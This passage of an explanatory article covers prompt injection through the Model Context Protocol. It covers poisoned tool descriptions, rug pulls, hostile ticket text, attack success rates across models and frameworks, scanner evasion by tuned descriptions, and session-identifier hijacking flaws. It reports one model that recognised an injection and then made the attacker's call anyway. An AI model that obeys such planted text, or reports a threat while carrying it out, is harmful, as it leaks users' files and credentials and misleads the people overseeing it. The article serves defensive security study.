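# Context injection through the Model Context Protocol and the theft of AI agents' hidden reasoning

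## How an agent's context is assembled and who can write to it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced it in late 2024. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since built it into their cloud services, according to their statements in the project's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By then, the protocol's software development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month, and Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An application that uses MCP collects text from several parties, many of them strangers to one another, and gives it all to one language model. An attacker who can add to that text may be able to steer the model.

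### What the model reads

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and repeatedly produces the next one. It keeps no information about the user or the task between calls, so any information it needs must be in the text it reads during each call, which is called its context. In a plain chat, the context is a system message with instructions for the model, followed by alternating user and assistant messages. OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models* describes this layout.

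An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the context and writes either an answer or a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model then reads the whole context again. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by what this loop lets it do: observe its surroundings, keep state over many turns, plan, and change things through tools or other agents. As the agent works, its context fills up with text no person has looked at. An orchestrator is software, often with a model of its own, that divides a job among agents and passes text between them, so that one agent's output becomes part of another's context.

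Take a company that makes pumps. Its staff have an assistant, and an employee asks it for a report on the week's complaints about a new model, with all pressures in metric units. An orchestrator gives the reading to a research agent and the writing to a reporting agent. Three MCP servers supply the tools:

- A ticket tracker, which an outside software firm runs for many companies at once. Anyone who has bought a pump can open a ticket.
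- A file store on the company's own machines, with contracts and design documents as well as old reports.
- A unit converter, a small free program by a developer whom nobody at the company knows. An employee found it in a public list.

The company has set things up in the simplest way, so both agents see the tools of all three servers.

### One exchange over MCP

MCP has three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, here the company's assistant. A server offers tools and data. A client is the host's connection to one server. The host creates a separate client for each server, so the assistant has three clients. The Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture overview distinguishes local servers, which run on the same machine as the host and typically serve one client, from remote servers, which typically serve many clients over HTTP. The unit converter is local and the ticket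 tracker is remote.

Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a simple format for sending requests from one program to another. A request contains the name of the method to run, its parameters and an identifier. The reply repeats the identifier so that the sender can match it to the request.

The exchange begins when a client asks its server for a tool list. The server returns, for each tool, a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that sets out the inputs the tool accepts. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and shows it to the model. Suppose the reporting agent comes across a complaint about a pump that fails at 90 psi. It has read that a conversion tool exists, so it writes a tool call. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right client, which sends a message like this one (without the version and capability data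 that every request also carries):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "convert_pressure",
    "arguments": { "value": 90, "from": "psi", "to": "bar" }
  }
}
```

The server returns a result, here a line of text giving 6.2 bar. The host appends that line to the context, and the model continues writing. The protocol does not require a person to approve the step. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call but leaves the design of the interface to the host.

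By the end of the job, the two agents' contexts contain text from at least six kinds of author:

| Text | Who wrote it | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The company's developers | At the start |
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | The developers of each server | At the start, and again when a server changes its list |
| Server instructions (optional general guidance) | The developers of each server | At the start, if the host uses them |
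| The request for a report | The employee | At the start of the job |
| Ticket text | Anyone who can open a ticket | When the research agent fetches it |
| Documents | Company staff, suppliers, earlier runs of the assistant | When an agent opens a file |
| Converted values and error messages | The unit converter | After each call |
| Findings | The research agent's model | When the orchestrator passes them to the reporting agent |

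Tool descriptions enter an agent's context before anyone uses the tool, and they occupy a privileged position there. Anthropic's developer guide explains that its interface combines the tool definitions and the developer's own system prompt into a special system prompt, with the definitions first. Microsoft's guide to an older interface for OpenAI models describes a similar arrangement. So if a company installs a unit converter by an unknown author, that author's text sits beside the company's own instructions even when nobody converts anything. However, OpenAI's newer models can search for rarely used tools and load their definitions only when needed, and MCP hosts can do something similar.

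Server instructions go further, since their whole purpose is to guide the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) describes them as an optional field for natural-language advice on using the server well. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reports a small test, covering 40 sessions of code review, of how often two models followed a preferred three-step procedure with and without an instruction from the server. GPT-5-Mini followed it in 2 of 10 sessions without the instruction and 8 of 10 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 10 to 9. The test had only ten sessions per condition and the instruction was benign, but a few words from a server visibly changed how one of the two models used its tools.

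The Model Context Protocol limits what a server can read more than what it can add to the model's context. One of its design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host keeps the full history and sends each server only what it needs, which limits what the unit converter can read. But the converter's description and results still enter the same context as the contracts, and the model that reads them can also call the file store.

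### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software handles a similar problem by keeping commands and data apart. A well-written database program sends the query through one channel and the customer's name through another, so the database never executes the name, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data, and receives the system message, the employee's request and the complaint about the pump as tokens in one sequence.

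Providers mark the parts of the context with special tokens that show where each message begins and whose it is, and they train the model to give some parts more weight than others. The marking can be fairly coarse. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that tool results go inside user messages, whereas some other providers give them their own role. Anthropic also trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results, and advises developers to put third-party content there and never in the system prompt. This advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with MCP, where third parties write the tool descriptions and the interface puts them into the system prompt.

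Training of this kind makes a model less likely to follow the wrong text, but it gives no guarantee, because the same network interprets a sentence and determines whether to act on it, and both behaviors are learned tendencies. The model also can't simply learn to ignore all instructions in tool results, because an employee who asks the assistant to follow the test procedure in a document wants it to follow such instructions. The 2025 post on server instructions warns server developers that "anything you ask a model to do is like rolling dice" and tells them to use fixed rules in code for anything that affects security. The same warning applies to a company that asks its model to ignore suspicious text.

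The programmer Simon Willison named this weakness prompt injection in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects data. People now use the phrase loosely, including for users who type something clever into a chatbot. Context injection is a more exact term for getting attacker-chosen text into a model's context so that the model acts on it. This harms the company only if the text reaches the context, the model follows it, and the agent has a tool or information that makes following it dangerous. A defence can target any of these conditions.

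In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security that describes the protocol's earlier version, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) also trace much of the trouble to the lack of strong isolation between context, metadata and executable instructions in many implementations. The July 2026 revision changed a good deal about how messages travel but did not fix this problem.

### Three things called a session

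People who discuss MCP security use the word "session" for three different things, and a control that protects one may not protect the others.

A transport session is a series of requests between one client and one server, grouped together by the protocol. In earlier versions, a remote server could issue an identifier that the client then repeated with every request. A conversation is the accumulated context of one model working for one user. For the research agent, this is everything it has read since it started, whichever server it came from. An orchestration run is one job that an orchestrator and its agents carry out using shared state. The pump report is a single run that contains both agents' conversations and many requests to three servers.

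Transport sessions rarely lined up with conversations. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that ended transport sessions, describes how clients used them in practice. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, so it covered every conversation in between. Web clients typically opened one per page load. Whether a subagent shared its parent's session depended on the host.

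A server's developer could not know which of these to expect, and a wrong guess could let one conversation affect another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless*, an account of a talk by two of the protocol's maintainers, describes how two conversations can share state through one server instance, so that instructions from one influence the other. Even a correct guess would not have given an orchestrator everything it needed. Alexander gives the example of several agents shopping together that need one shared basket but separate browsers. If they share a session, they overwrite each other's browsers, and if they have separate sessions, they lose the shared basket.

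The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the specification of 28 July 2026 removed transport sessions. Conversations and orchestration runs remain, since they exist in the host and the orchestrator, and MCP does not prescribe how an application manages its context. A server that has to remember something between requests now issues a state handle, an identifier that the client sends back. The handle arrives in a tool result and the model has to copy it into the next tool call, so it sits in the same context as everything else in the table above.

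### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text in which they work through a problem, before they answer. This tends to improve their answers to hard questions. For example, a model asked whether three tickets describe the same fault might compare serial numbers, suspect a seal, and notice that one customer was using the wrong fluid before writing a two-line answer. When the provider withholds the chain of thought from the user, it is called hidden reasoning. Users generally get a reasoning summary instead, which a model writes from the full text. The summary leaves things out, so a reader cannot reconstruct every step from it.

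When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for signs of trouble as reasons to withhold the full text of the model's reasoning. Monitoring works best if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning presentable, and a company may not want to show customers the unpolished text. A rival with enough full traces could also train its own model to imitate them, for much less than it cost to develop the original.

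Hidden reasoning can also contain other people's secrets. When the research agent works out whether a complaint falls under a supplier's contract, it is likely to repeat parts of the contract in its reasoning. Some of the content that the provider considers its own trade secret therefore belongs to the pump company.

When an agent's model pauses to call a tool, it needs its earlier reasoning back once the result arrives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore send that reasoning to the client as encrypted blocks, as Willison (2026) notes in a post on research into stealing them. The client sends the blocks back with later requests.

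### Attackers and trust boundaries

An attacker who runs a malicious server has the most opportunity to write to the agent's context. In the example, this would be whoever wrote the unit converter, since that person controls the tool's description, results and error messages. Chu observes that the agent cannot distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. The protocol does not verify the name a server gives for itself, so the name proves nothing. A careful check at installation is not enough either, because the tool can change later. Gaire and colleagues describe developers who alter a tool's definition after users have come to trust it, and supply-chain attackers who slip a tampered update into a legitimate product. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, and a host that has subscribed to such notices typically fetches the new descriptions, even mid-conversation.

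An outsider can write to an agent's context without running a server. Anyone who opens a ticket with the pump company writes text that the research agent will fetch, and the tracker is working as intended when it delivers that text. The outsider has less control than someone running a malicious server and has to hope that an agent reads the ticket, but the attack needs no installation and no login beyond the one every customer has. The effect can also be delayed. Chu gives the example of an agent that finds a document in a routine web search, which corrupts its long-term memory and affects unrelated work weeks later.

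The attacker could also be another customer of the same server. The software firm that runs the ticket tracker may well serve one of the pump company's competitors, which would have valid credentials for its own tickets. This attacker relies on the server confusing one customer with another. It may want to receive the pump company's replies or act under its name, without writing anything into anyone's context.

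The last attacker is an ordinary user of a model API, the interface through which developers pay to send requests to a model. This user may have no connection to the pump company and may instead want to steal the hidden reasoning of the provider's model. The user can attack by altering the message history, which the client often supplies anew with each request. *Trusted Message History*, a guide for users of the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, warns that an agent treats its history as trusted input, and that a forged tool result placed there can misrepresent what a tool returned. A company that lets outsiders supply the history for its own agents has the same problem.

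These attackers meet the company's assistant at different trust boundaries, places where text or authority passes between parties that should not fully trust each other:

- Between the host and the unit converter. Descriptions and results come in from a stranger, and whatever the model puts into a tool call goes out to one.
- Between the host and the ticket tracker. The company trusts the software firm with its tickets, but has no reason to trust it with its contracts.
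- Inside the tracker, between the person who writes a ticket and the company that reads it.
- Inside the tracker again, between the pump company and the firm's other customers.
- Between the host and the model provider, which receives the whole context and sends back answers and encrypted reasoning.
- Between the research agent and the reporting agent.

The file store is inside the company's outer boundaries, but some of its contents may come from outside them. A report that the assistant saved last month may quote a ticket, and an agent that opens the report today will find it among the company's own documents. The boundary between the two agents is just as easy to overlook, because both belong to the company and no MCP message has to cross it. The orchestrator passes text from one agent to the other, so a sentence from a stranger's ticket can reach the reporting agent as part of the research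 agent's findings, with nothing to show where it came from.

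## Instructions planted in tool descriptions and tool results

The author of the pump company's unit converter controls the tool's description, which both agents read on every job. The author could add an instruction for the model to send a file to an outside address whenever someone asks for a report. Tool poisoning is context injection through a tool's description or schema. The security company Invariant Labs drew attention to it in April 2025. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attacks of this and related kinds on 18 models. Overall, 22.9% of the attempts succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for the most resistant model to 49.7% for the least resistant.

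### From the tool list into the context

The planted instruction arrives with the tool list when the assistant starts, before the employee has typed anything. When the employee asks for the report, the model reads the request together with the planted text. The host normally asks for permission when the model tries to call a tool, and by then the model has already taken the instruction into account.

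*Jumping the line* (2025), a post from the security firm Trail of Bits, named this attack line jumping because it takes effect before the checks meant to stop it begin. The firm's example was a tool whose description invented a technical requirement for every command on the user's computer. A model that followed the description would add a few characters to each command, which would open the user's home directory to everyone. Claude Desktop and the other clients the firm tried followed the instruction while using other servers' tools.

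Anyone can check that tool descriptions reach the model. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security researcher's blog, shows the part of Claude Desktop's system prompt that lists the tools, with titles, descriptions and parameter names exactly as the servers supplied them. In a harmless test, the researcher wrote a tool description that told the model to tell a joke and not to call the tool afterwards. Claude told the joke and never called the tool. The post also demonstrates a similar effect in ChatGPT through an interface unrelated to MCP, so the weakness comes from the general practice of describing tools to a model in prose.

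Asking for permission before each tool call still helps, because the model can't move a file without calling a tool. But the employee sees a request to open a document in the company's own file store, which looks reasonable during work on a report. Trail of Bits adds that many programming tools with built-in assistants let users have commands run automatically, and that people often consult an assistant on subjects they know too little about to spot a bad command. Asking for permission also doesn't stop an instruction that only changes the model's answer, such as one to leave out a security warning.

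### Where the text sits and when it changes

A person who carefully reads the whole tool list, including every parameter's explanation, will find most poisoned descriptions. Embrace The Red avoided detection by writing instructions in Unicode characters that Claude's interface did not display but the model could still read. This technique may no longer work, because Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks with encoded Unicode text failed in all 209 attempts.

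Even a careful reading of a tool's description does not protect against what researchers call a rug pull, in which the description changes after users have come to trust the tool. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that clients have no built-in way to detect a change made after the user approves a tool, and the operator of a malicious server has no reason to announce one. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined request the tool list at most once per session and don't compare it with an earlier one. The assistant therefore loads the new description the next time someone starts it, and nothing flags the change unless the host has pinned the approved version.

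Implicit poisoning is harder to see in the logs because the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The converter's description might contain a rule about the file store that leads the model to misuse it. A monitor that watches for suspicious calls to unfamiliar tools finds none, and restrictions on what a new tool may do don't help, because the agent does the damage with a tool the company already trusts.

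Hostile text in a legitimate tool's result, such as a customer's ticket, enters the context only after the agent has called the tool, and it is different every time, so nobody can review it in advance. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a method for predicting such weaknesses from tool descriptions alone. A check against the servers' source code confirmed 75.5% of the predictions at least partly. Where a prediction failed, the tool had usually discarded the hostile text by accident, for example because it returned only a count or an identifier. Deliberate protection was rare. The ticket tracker lacks this accidental protection because the research agent needs to read what customers wrote.

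Instructions that work in a tool result may fail in a tool description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. The paper suggests that a tool result gets a lot of attention because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many standing entries, and the model ignores a command there if it is unrelated to the user's request. If this is right, testing one route would reveal little about the other.

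### Twelve set-ups and eighteen models

An agent framework is a library that connects a model to its tools and runs the loop in which the model calls them. Shaikh and Montaruli tested eleven popular frameworks, plus OpenAI's API used directly, with all 18 models and all 45 attack scenarios. In each attempt, the agent had access to a malicious server and to an honest one with tools for files and web requests. It received a harmless task, with a planted secret in a nearby folder. The researchers ran a web server as the attacker's and recorded every request it received. Most earlier benchmarks only counted the tool calls a model wrote, without running them.

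The full grid has 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 gave a usable verdict and 2,113 counted as successes for the attacker. These successes vary a good deal in seriousness:

- In 255 cases, the secret arrived at the attacker's web server.
- In 487 cases, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret.
- In 1,371 cases, the agent made a call that served the attacker's purpose, but nothing reached the web server.

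So the secret demonstrably leaked in only 2.8% of usable attempts, but that figure understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases, the call went to one of the malicious server's own tools, which in the experiment only recorded it and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

Over half of the scenarios put their instructions into descriptions fairly directly, and 27.2% of those attempts succeeded. The class with the highest success rate, at 51.9%, was "parameter binding", which concerns the values in a tool call. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that their most effective attack changed one value, such as the recipient of an email, without changing the choice of tool. Claims of special authority within the protocol succeeded in only 3.3% of attempts. Instructions in Chinese or German that posed as compliance rules succeeded in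 66.0% of attempts, which suggests that models' training against such text is weaker outside English.

Attack success rates varied much more between models than between most frameworks. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 1.9% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.4% against GPT-5.5. The rates for DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro were all above 40%. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. In 4 of its 10 failures, Sonnet 5 wrote that it had noticed a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway, so a host can't rely on the model's warning and has to block the call.

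### What the surrounding software changes

Nine of the twelve set-ups, including the direct API with no framework, had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that none checks the content of a tool description before passing it to the model. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a separate study of agent safety with a similar result, in which the software around the model accounted for only 0.5% of the variation.

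The three exceptions come from design choices that had nothing to do with poisoning:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server copied the name of an honest tool, and registration failed before the model saw anything.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completes the outgoing call that the planted text asks for. The model still writes the call, so another way of executing it would let the attack through.
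- smolagents (34.4%) has the model write code and presents tools as Python objects with their descriptions attached. The researchers think that this sidesteps safety training based on the usual format for tool calls.

When the blocked registrations are excluded, 123 of the remaining 492 attempts against Pydantic AI succeeded, or 25%, the same rate as for the other frameworks. The comparison is also slightly unfair to five of those frameworks, including LangChain. Their own adapters would have failed or dropped one of the two tools when names clashed, so the researchers' test code merged the two servers' tool lists itself and kept the malicious version.

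Frameworks with similar averages can also differ on a given model. Among the nine similar set-ups, the median gap between a model's best and worst framework was 10.2 percentage points, and the largest was 36.5 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. A company that has already chosen a model may therefore still benefit from comparing frameworks, although the study does not explain what causes these gaps.

Finished applications differ more visibly because they determine what a person sees and approves. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report testing four poisoned tools on seven MCP clients in November 2025. The first tool was meant to make the model read files containing credentials and pass their contents in an extra parameter. The second was presented as having priority over all other tools so that it could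 log the user's actions. The third was meant to make the model produce a link with a misleading label, and the fourth to make it download and run a script. "Partial" in the table means that the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

| Client | Model | Files | Logging | Link | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
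| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their data can't support this, because the clients did not all run the same model. Cursor's poor results could be due to its design, the models it picked, or both. They also rank Cline among the two safest clients, although it ran the script, and report a 0% attack success rate for Claude Desktop despite one partial result. The script test is a weaker test of poisoning than the other three, because Cursor and Cline acted when "explicitly instructed",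 apparently by the user.

The three clients that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 allow a fairer comparison. None of them failed a test completely, and each had one partial result, on a different test. Some of these differences come from the interface. Continue produced the misleading link but showed the real address when the user hovered over it, and Claude Code runs in a terminal, where the model could not make such a link. Claude Desktop asks for approval and displays the parameters of a call, but the user has to scroll sideways to read a long value, so stolen text can be out of view. Claude Desktop's refusal to read the credentials came from the model.

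Clients and frameworks can also filter tool descriptions, but five of the seven clients had no automatic check. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple filter that looks for encoded text, unusual length and patterns typical of instructions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, six of them because they mentioned a neighbouring tool, which helpful descriptions often do. In the 25 scenarios it missed, the instructions were worded differently or arrived outside the description, for instance in a tool's result. A filter like this is still worth having because it takes little effort to add.

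Vendors have so far been reluctant to address this. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain replied that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. The maintainers of MCP's development kit said that protection against rug pulls comes from the host's review of tool calls. Microsoft, responding about the AutoGen framework, wrote that an attacker must already control a server and that its documentation describes servers as trusted.

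Microsoft's answer is partly right. The unit converter is a program on the company's own machine, and unless something confines it, it could steal files without using a model. The answer is less convincing for a remote server or a confined local one, where poisoned text lets the attacker use tools and logins that the server itself does not have. It also doesn't cover the ticket tracker, which can be trustworthy and still deliver a stranger's instructions.

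### Attackers who adapt

Both of these studies used scenarios fixed in advance. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of descriptions for implicit poisoning. One language model drafts a description, a second checks whether it looks malicious, and a third receives sample requests to test whether the draft works. The first model then uses the results to write another draft, usually for at most three rounds.

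Li and colleagues compared these descriptions with handwritten ones in 548 test cases, on 12 settings of models that are now fairly old. The attack success rate rose from 48.2% with handwritten descriptions to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and from 44.8% to 78.4% for DeepSeek-V3. It rose by more than 10 points in 8 of the 12 settings, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. An attack counted as a success if the model called the tool the attacker wanted, even if no harm followed, and each setting had only one run. The attacker did not need access to the victim's model, because descriptions tuned on Qwen3-32B worked on models from other companies.

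The tuned descriptions were also harder to detect. When it ran on o1-mini, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the handwritten tools and 1.0% of the tuned ones. On a smaller model, it flagged 0.3% of the tuned ones. The scanner missed most of the handwritten tools too, so these low rates are due as much to its weakness as to the tuning. A second detector on o1-mini caught 77.4% of the handwritten descriptions and 31.4% of the tuned ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models detect more of the tuned descriptions.

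The cross-framework study's 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that some models may resist them partly because their training included similar attacks. Nobody in these studies tuned an attack against Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Their rates of 0.4% and 1.5% therefore measure how well they resist known attacks, and a patient attacker would probably do better.

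### Whether stronger models are easier to poison

MCPTox, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, was the first large test of tool poisoning and supplied the handwritten descriptions for MCP-ITP. It used 353 tools from 45 real servers. The researchers generated poisoned descriptions with the help of language models and checked them by hand. They report 1,348 test cases, although their breakdown adds up to 1,497. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases.

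They also reported that more capable models were often more susceptible, and reasoned that the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions. Their best evidence is that turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate against Qwen3-32B from 23.7% to 58.5%, with large increases for the other three Qwen3 models too. The evidence on model size is less consistent. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for the 14-billion, 58.5% for the 32-billion and 50.6% for the 235-billion.

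For a while, other studies reported similar results. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), which ran real tools and covered every stage of tool use, also found that stronger models were more susceptible. Li and colleagues also observed the effect of reasoning, but they used the same Qwen3 family and test cases from MCPTox, so their result is not fully independent.

The 2026 results no longer support the general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. In the cross-framework study, attacks succeeded in 12.5% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% against Sonnet 4.5, but in less than 2% against the three newer Claude models. The rate was 3.6% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 44.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In MCPTox, R1 had one of the highest rates, at 70.9%. The two studies used different attacks and counted results differently, so this does not prove that R1 itself improved,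 but it does show that a model's rank in one study may be a poor predictor of its rank in another. Mistral's models still fit the older pattern, with a rate of 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 and 43.7% for its more capable successor, Mistral Large 3.

Shaikh and Montaruli think that each provider's investment in safety training explains most of this. They did not test that explanation, but it is the most plausible one. A model that is good at following instructions will also follow planted ones unless someone has trained it to tell them apart from legitimate ones, and by 2026 some providers had evidently done that training much better than others.

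Training may also help against only some attacks. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with three newer ones on WebMCP, a related scheme through which web pages offer tools to agents. Attacks that relied on the wording of a description mostly succeeded less often against the newer models, in one case falling from an average of 74% to 59%. Two attacks that relied on getting a tool registered still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time, so a company can't expect a better model to fix a weakness in how tools are registered.

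### Reading an attack success rate

A deployer can use these rates to compare models tested with the same attacks under the same conditions. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole grid twice, and the overall rate differed by only 0.1 points. The gap between 1.5% and 49.7% is large enough to guide a purchase. Comparing a rate of 24% in one study with 34% in another is mostly meaningless, because the studies count different things. MCPTox counted calls that the model wrote as successes, while Huang and colleagues judged success themselves and included an intermediate grade.

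Attack success rates can also depend on which results a study excludes. MCPTox ignores invalid outputs, so a model that often produces them is judged only on its valid ones. The cross-framework study excludes errors. For Claude Fable 5, many of these were attacks that the provider's content filter blocked before the model had written anything, so a company that uses the model without that filter can't assume the same protection. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise the model's rate from 0.4% to 13.5%. A model can also pass by accident. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), a study of attacks through tool metadata, GPT-5 passed on two servers because its tool calls were incompatible with the set-up and it never reached the attack.

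Reported counts of successful attacks can be wrong. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their own MCP poisoning test, which had seemed to show that some attacks succeeded when the tool information was poisoned and none did when it was clean. Their grading program was given labels showing which cases were poisoned, and it could record an attack only in those. The same harmless behaviour therefore counted as a successful attack in one condition and as normal work in the other. After they corrected this, 58 of the recorded attacks were reclassified as ordinary, authorised completions of the task. Three real transfers of protected data remained, along with one case of unauthorised forwarding. The 10,200 runs also contained only 180 distinct requests, and the models always gave the same output to the same input, so the test provided less evidence than the number of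 runs suggested.

Even a well-measured success rate only covers cases where the hostile text is already in the context. It doesn't measure how likely the pump company is to install a malicious converter, or how much the attacker could reach if it did. The rate also applies to a single attempt, whereas the model reads a poisoned description on every job. If each of 100 jobs carried an independent 1.5% risk, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent. The second run of the cross-framework study gave the same verdict as the first in 93.5% of cases, so an attack that fails once will often fail again, though the converter's author can rewrite the description as often as they like.

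## Stolen session identifiers and replies sent to the wrong client

Poisoned tool descriptions and hostile tickets reach the pump company's assistant through channels that are working as intended, but text can also reach it when a server mixes up its clients. The firm that runs the ticket tracker serves many companies at once, so its software has to identify who sent each message and which connection should get the reply. Until July 2026, MCP let servers use a session identifier for this. Several implementations did so incorrectly, including some of the protocol's official development kits, the libraries developers use to build servers and clients.

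### What a session identifier did

In the older protocol, a client's first message to a server was a handshake that gave the client's protocol version and capabilities. A remote server could answer with a session identifier, which the client had to include in a header of every later request. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate, this tied the client to the machine that had issued the identifier. An operator with several machines needed a load balancer that always sent a given client to the same machine, and a shared store of session data.

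A server could reply on the connection that had carried the request, or send messages on a separate stream that the client kept open, for example to announce that the server's tools had changed. If a stream broke, the client could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The server also used the session identifier to find the right stream, so someone else who had the identifier might be able to send requests as the client or have messages delivered to the client.

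The security guidance for the last version of the protocol that had sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes both attacks as session hijacking. In client impersonation, the attacker obtains a session identifier and sends requests with it. If the server checks nothing else, it treats the attacker as the legitimate user. In the ticket tracker example, the attacker could then read or close the pump company's tickets.

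In event insertion, the attacker gets a message delivered to the victim's client. The guidance assumes a server that runs on several machines:

1. The pump company's client connects to one of the tracker's machines and receives an identifier.
2. The attacker sends a message with the same identifier to another of the tracker's machines.
3. That machine puts the resulting event into a shared queue, filed under the identifier.
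4. The machine that serves the pump company checks the queue, finds the event and sends it on.
5. The client accepts the event as a message from the tracker and acts on it.

The attacker can also start a request and break the connection before the reply arrives, so that the victim's client collects the reply when it resumes its stream. If a server changes its tool list as a result of a call, the attacker may be able to switch on tools in the victim's session without the victim knowing. In each case, the text comes from a server the company has good reason to trust, and the attacker doesn't need anyone to install anything malicious or have to wait for an agent to open a ticket.

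Both attacks work only if the attacker obtains a session identifier and the server accepts it without further checks. The guidance therefore requires servers to generate unpredictable identifiers, check the authorisation of every request, and never accept a session as proof of identity. It also recommends storing session data under both the user's identity and the session identifier.

Two of the official kits fell short of this. Before version 1.27.2, the Python kit matched requests to sessions without checking who had logged in, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The identifiers were random, so an attacker first had to find one in a log or by watching network traffic, according to PT Security's *PT-2026-60667*. The corrected version records who created each session and responds to anyone else as if the session did not exist. But some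 hosted applications use a single registration for all their users when they connect to a server, and the kit can tell those users apart only if the server's code passes it each user's identity.

The official Ruby kit had a similar flaw that let an attacker read as well as write. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) explains that the kit stored one event stream per identifier and did not check who was opening it. Anyone with a stolen identifier could take over the stream and receive the victim's messages. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.9.2.

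### Memory addresses as identifiers

An attacker needs some luck or a foothold on the network to steal a random identifier. With oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to the C++ web framework Oat++, an attacker could collect identifiers in advance. The security company JFrog found this flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-6515. Its *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains that the software used the memory address of each session's data as the session's identifier. When a program releases memory, the system often reuses its address soon afterwards. An attacker could therefore open and close many sessions, note their identifiers, and wait for the server to assign one of them to a real client.

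The flaw affected an old transport in which the client keeps one connection open for replies and sends its requests separately to an address containing the session identifier. An attacker who knew the identifier could send requests to the same address. The server processed them as the victim's and sent the replies over the victim's open connection, along with the replies to the victim's own requests.

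The attacker did not receive those replies, so this was mainly a way of writing to someone else's context. The attacker could insert only text that the server would return, such as the result of a tool call or one of the ready-made prompts that MCP servers can offer. How much this limits an attacker depends on the server. A unit converter returns only numbers, but if a ticket tracker had the same flaw, an outsider could write a ticket and then request it in the pump company's session.

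JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that returned the names of Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, the attacker's requests made the server return the name of a malicious one. Claude recommended it, and the reply to the user's own request was lost. A programmer who followed the recommendation would have installed the attacker's code.

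Several conditions had to hold for this to work:

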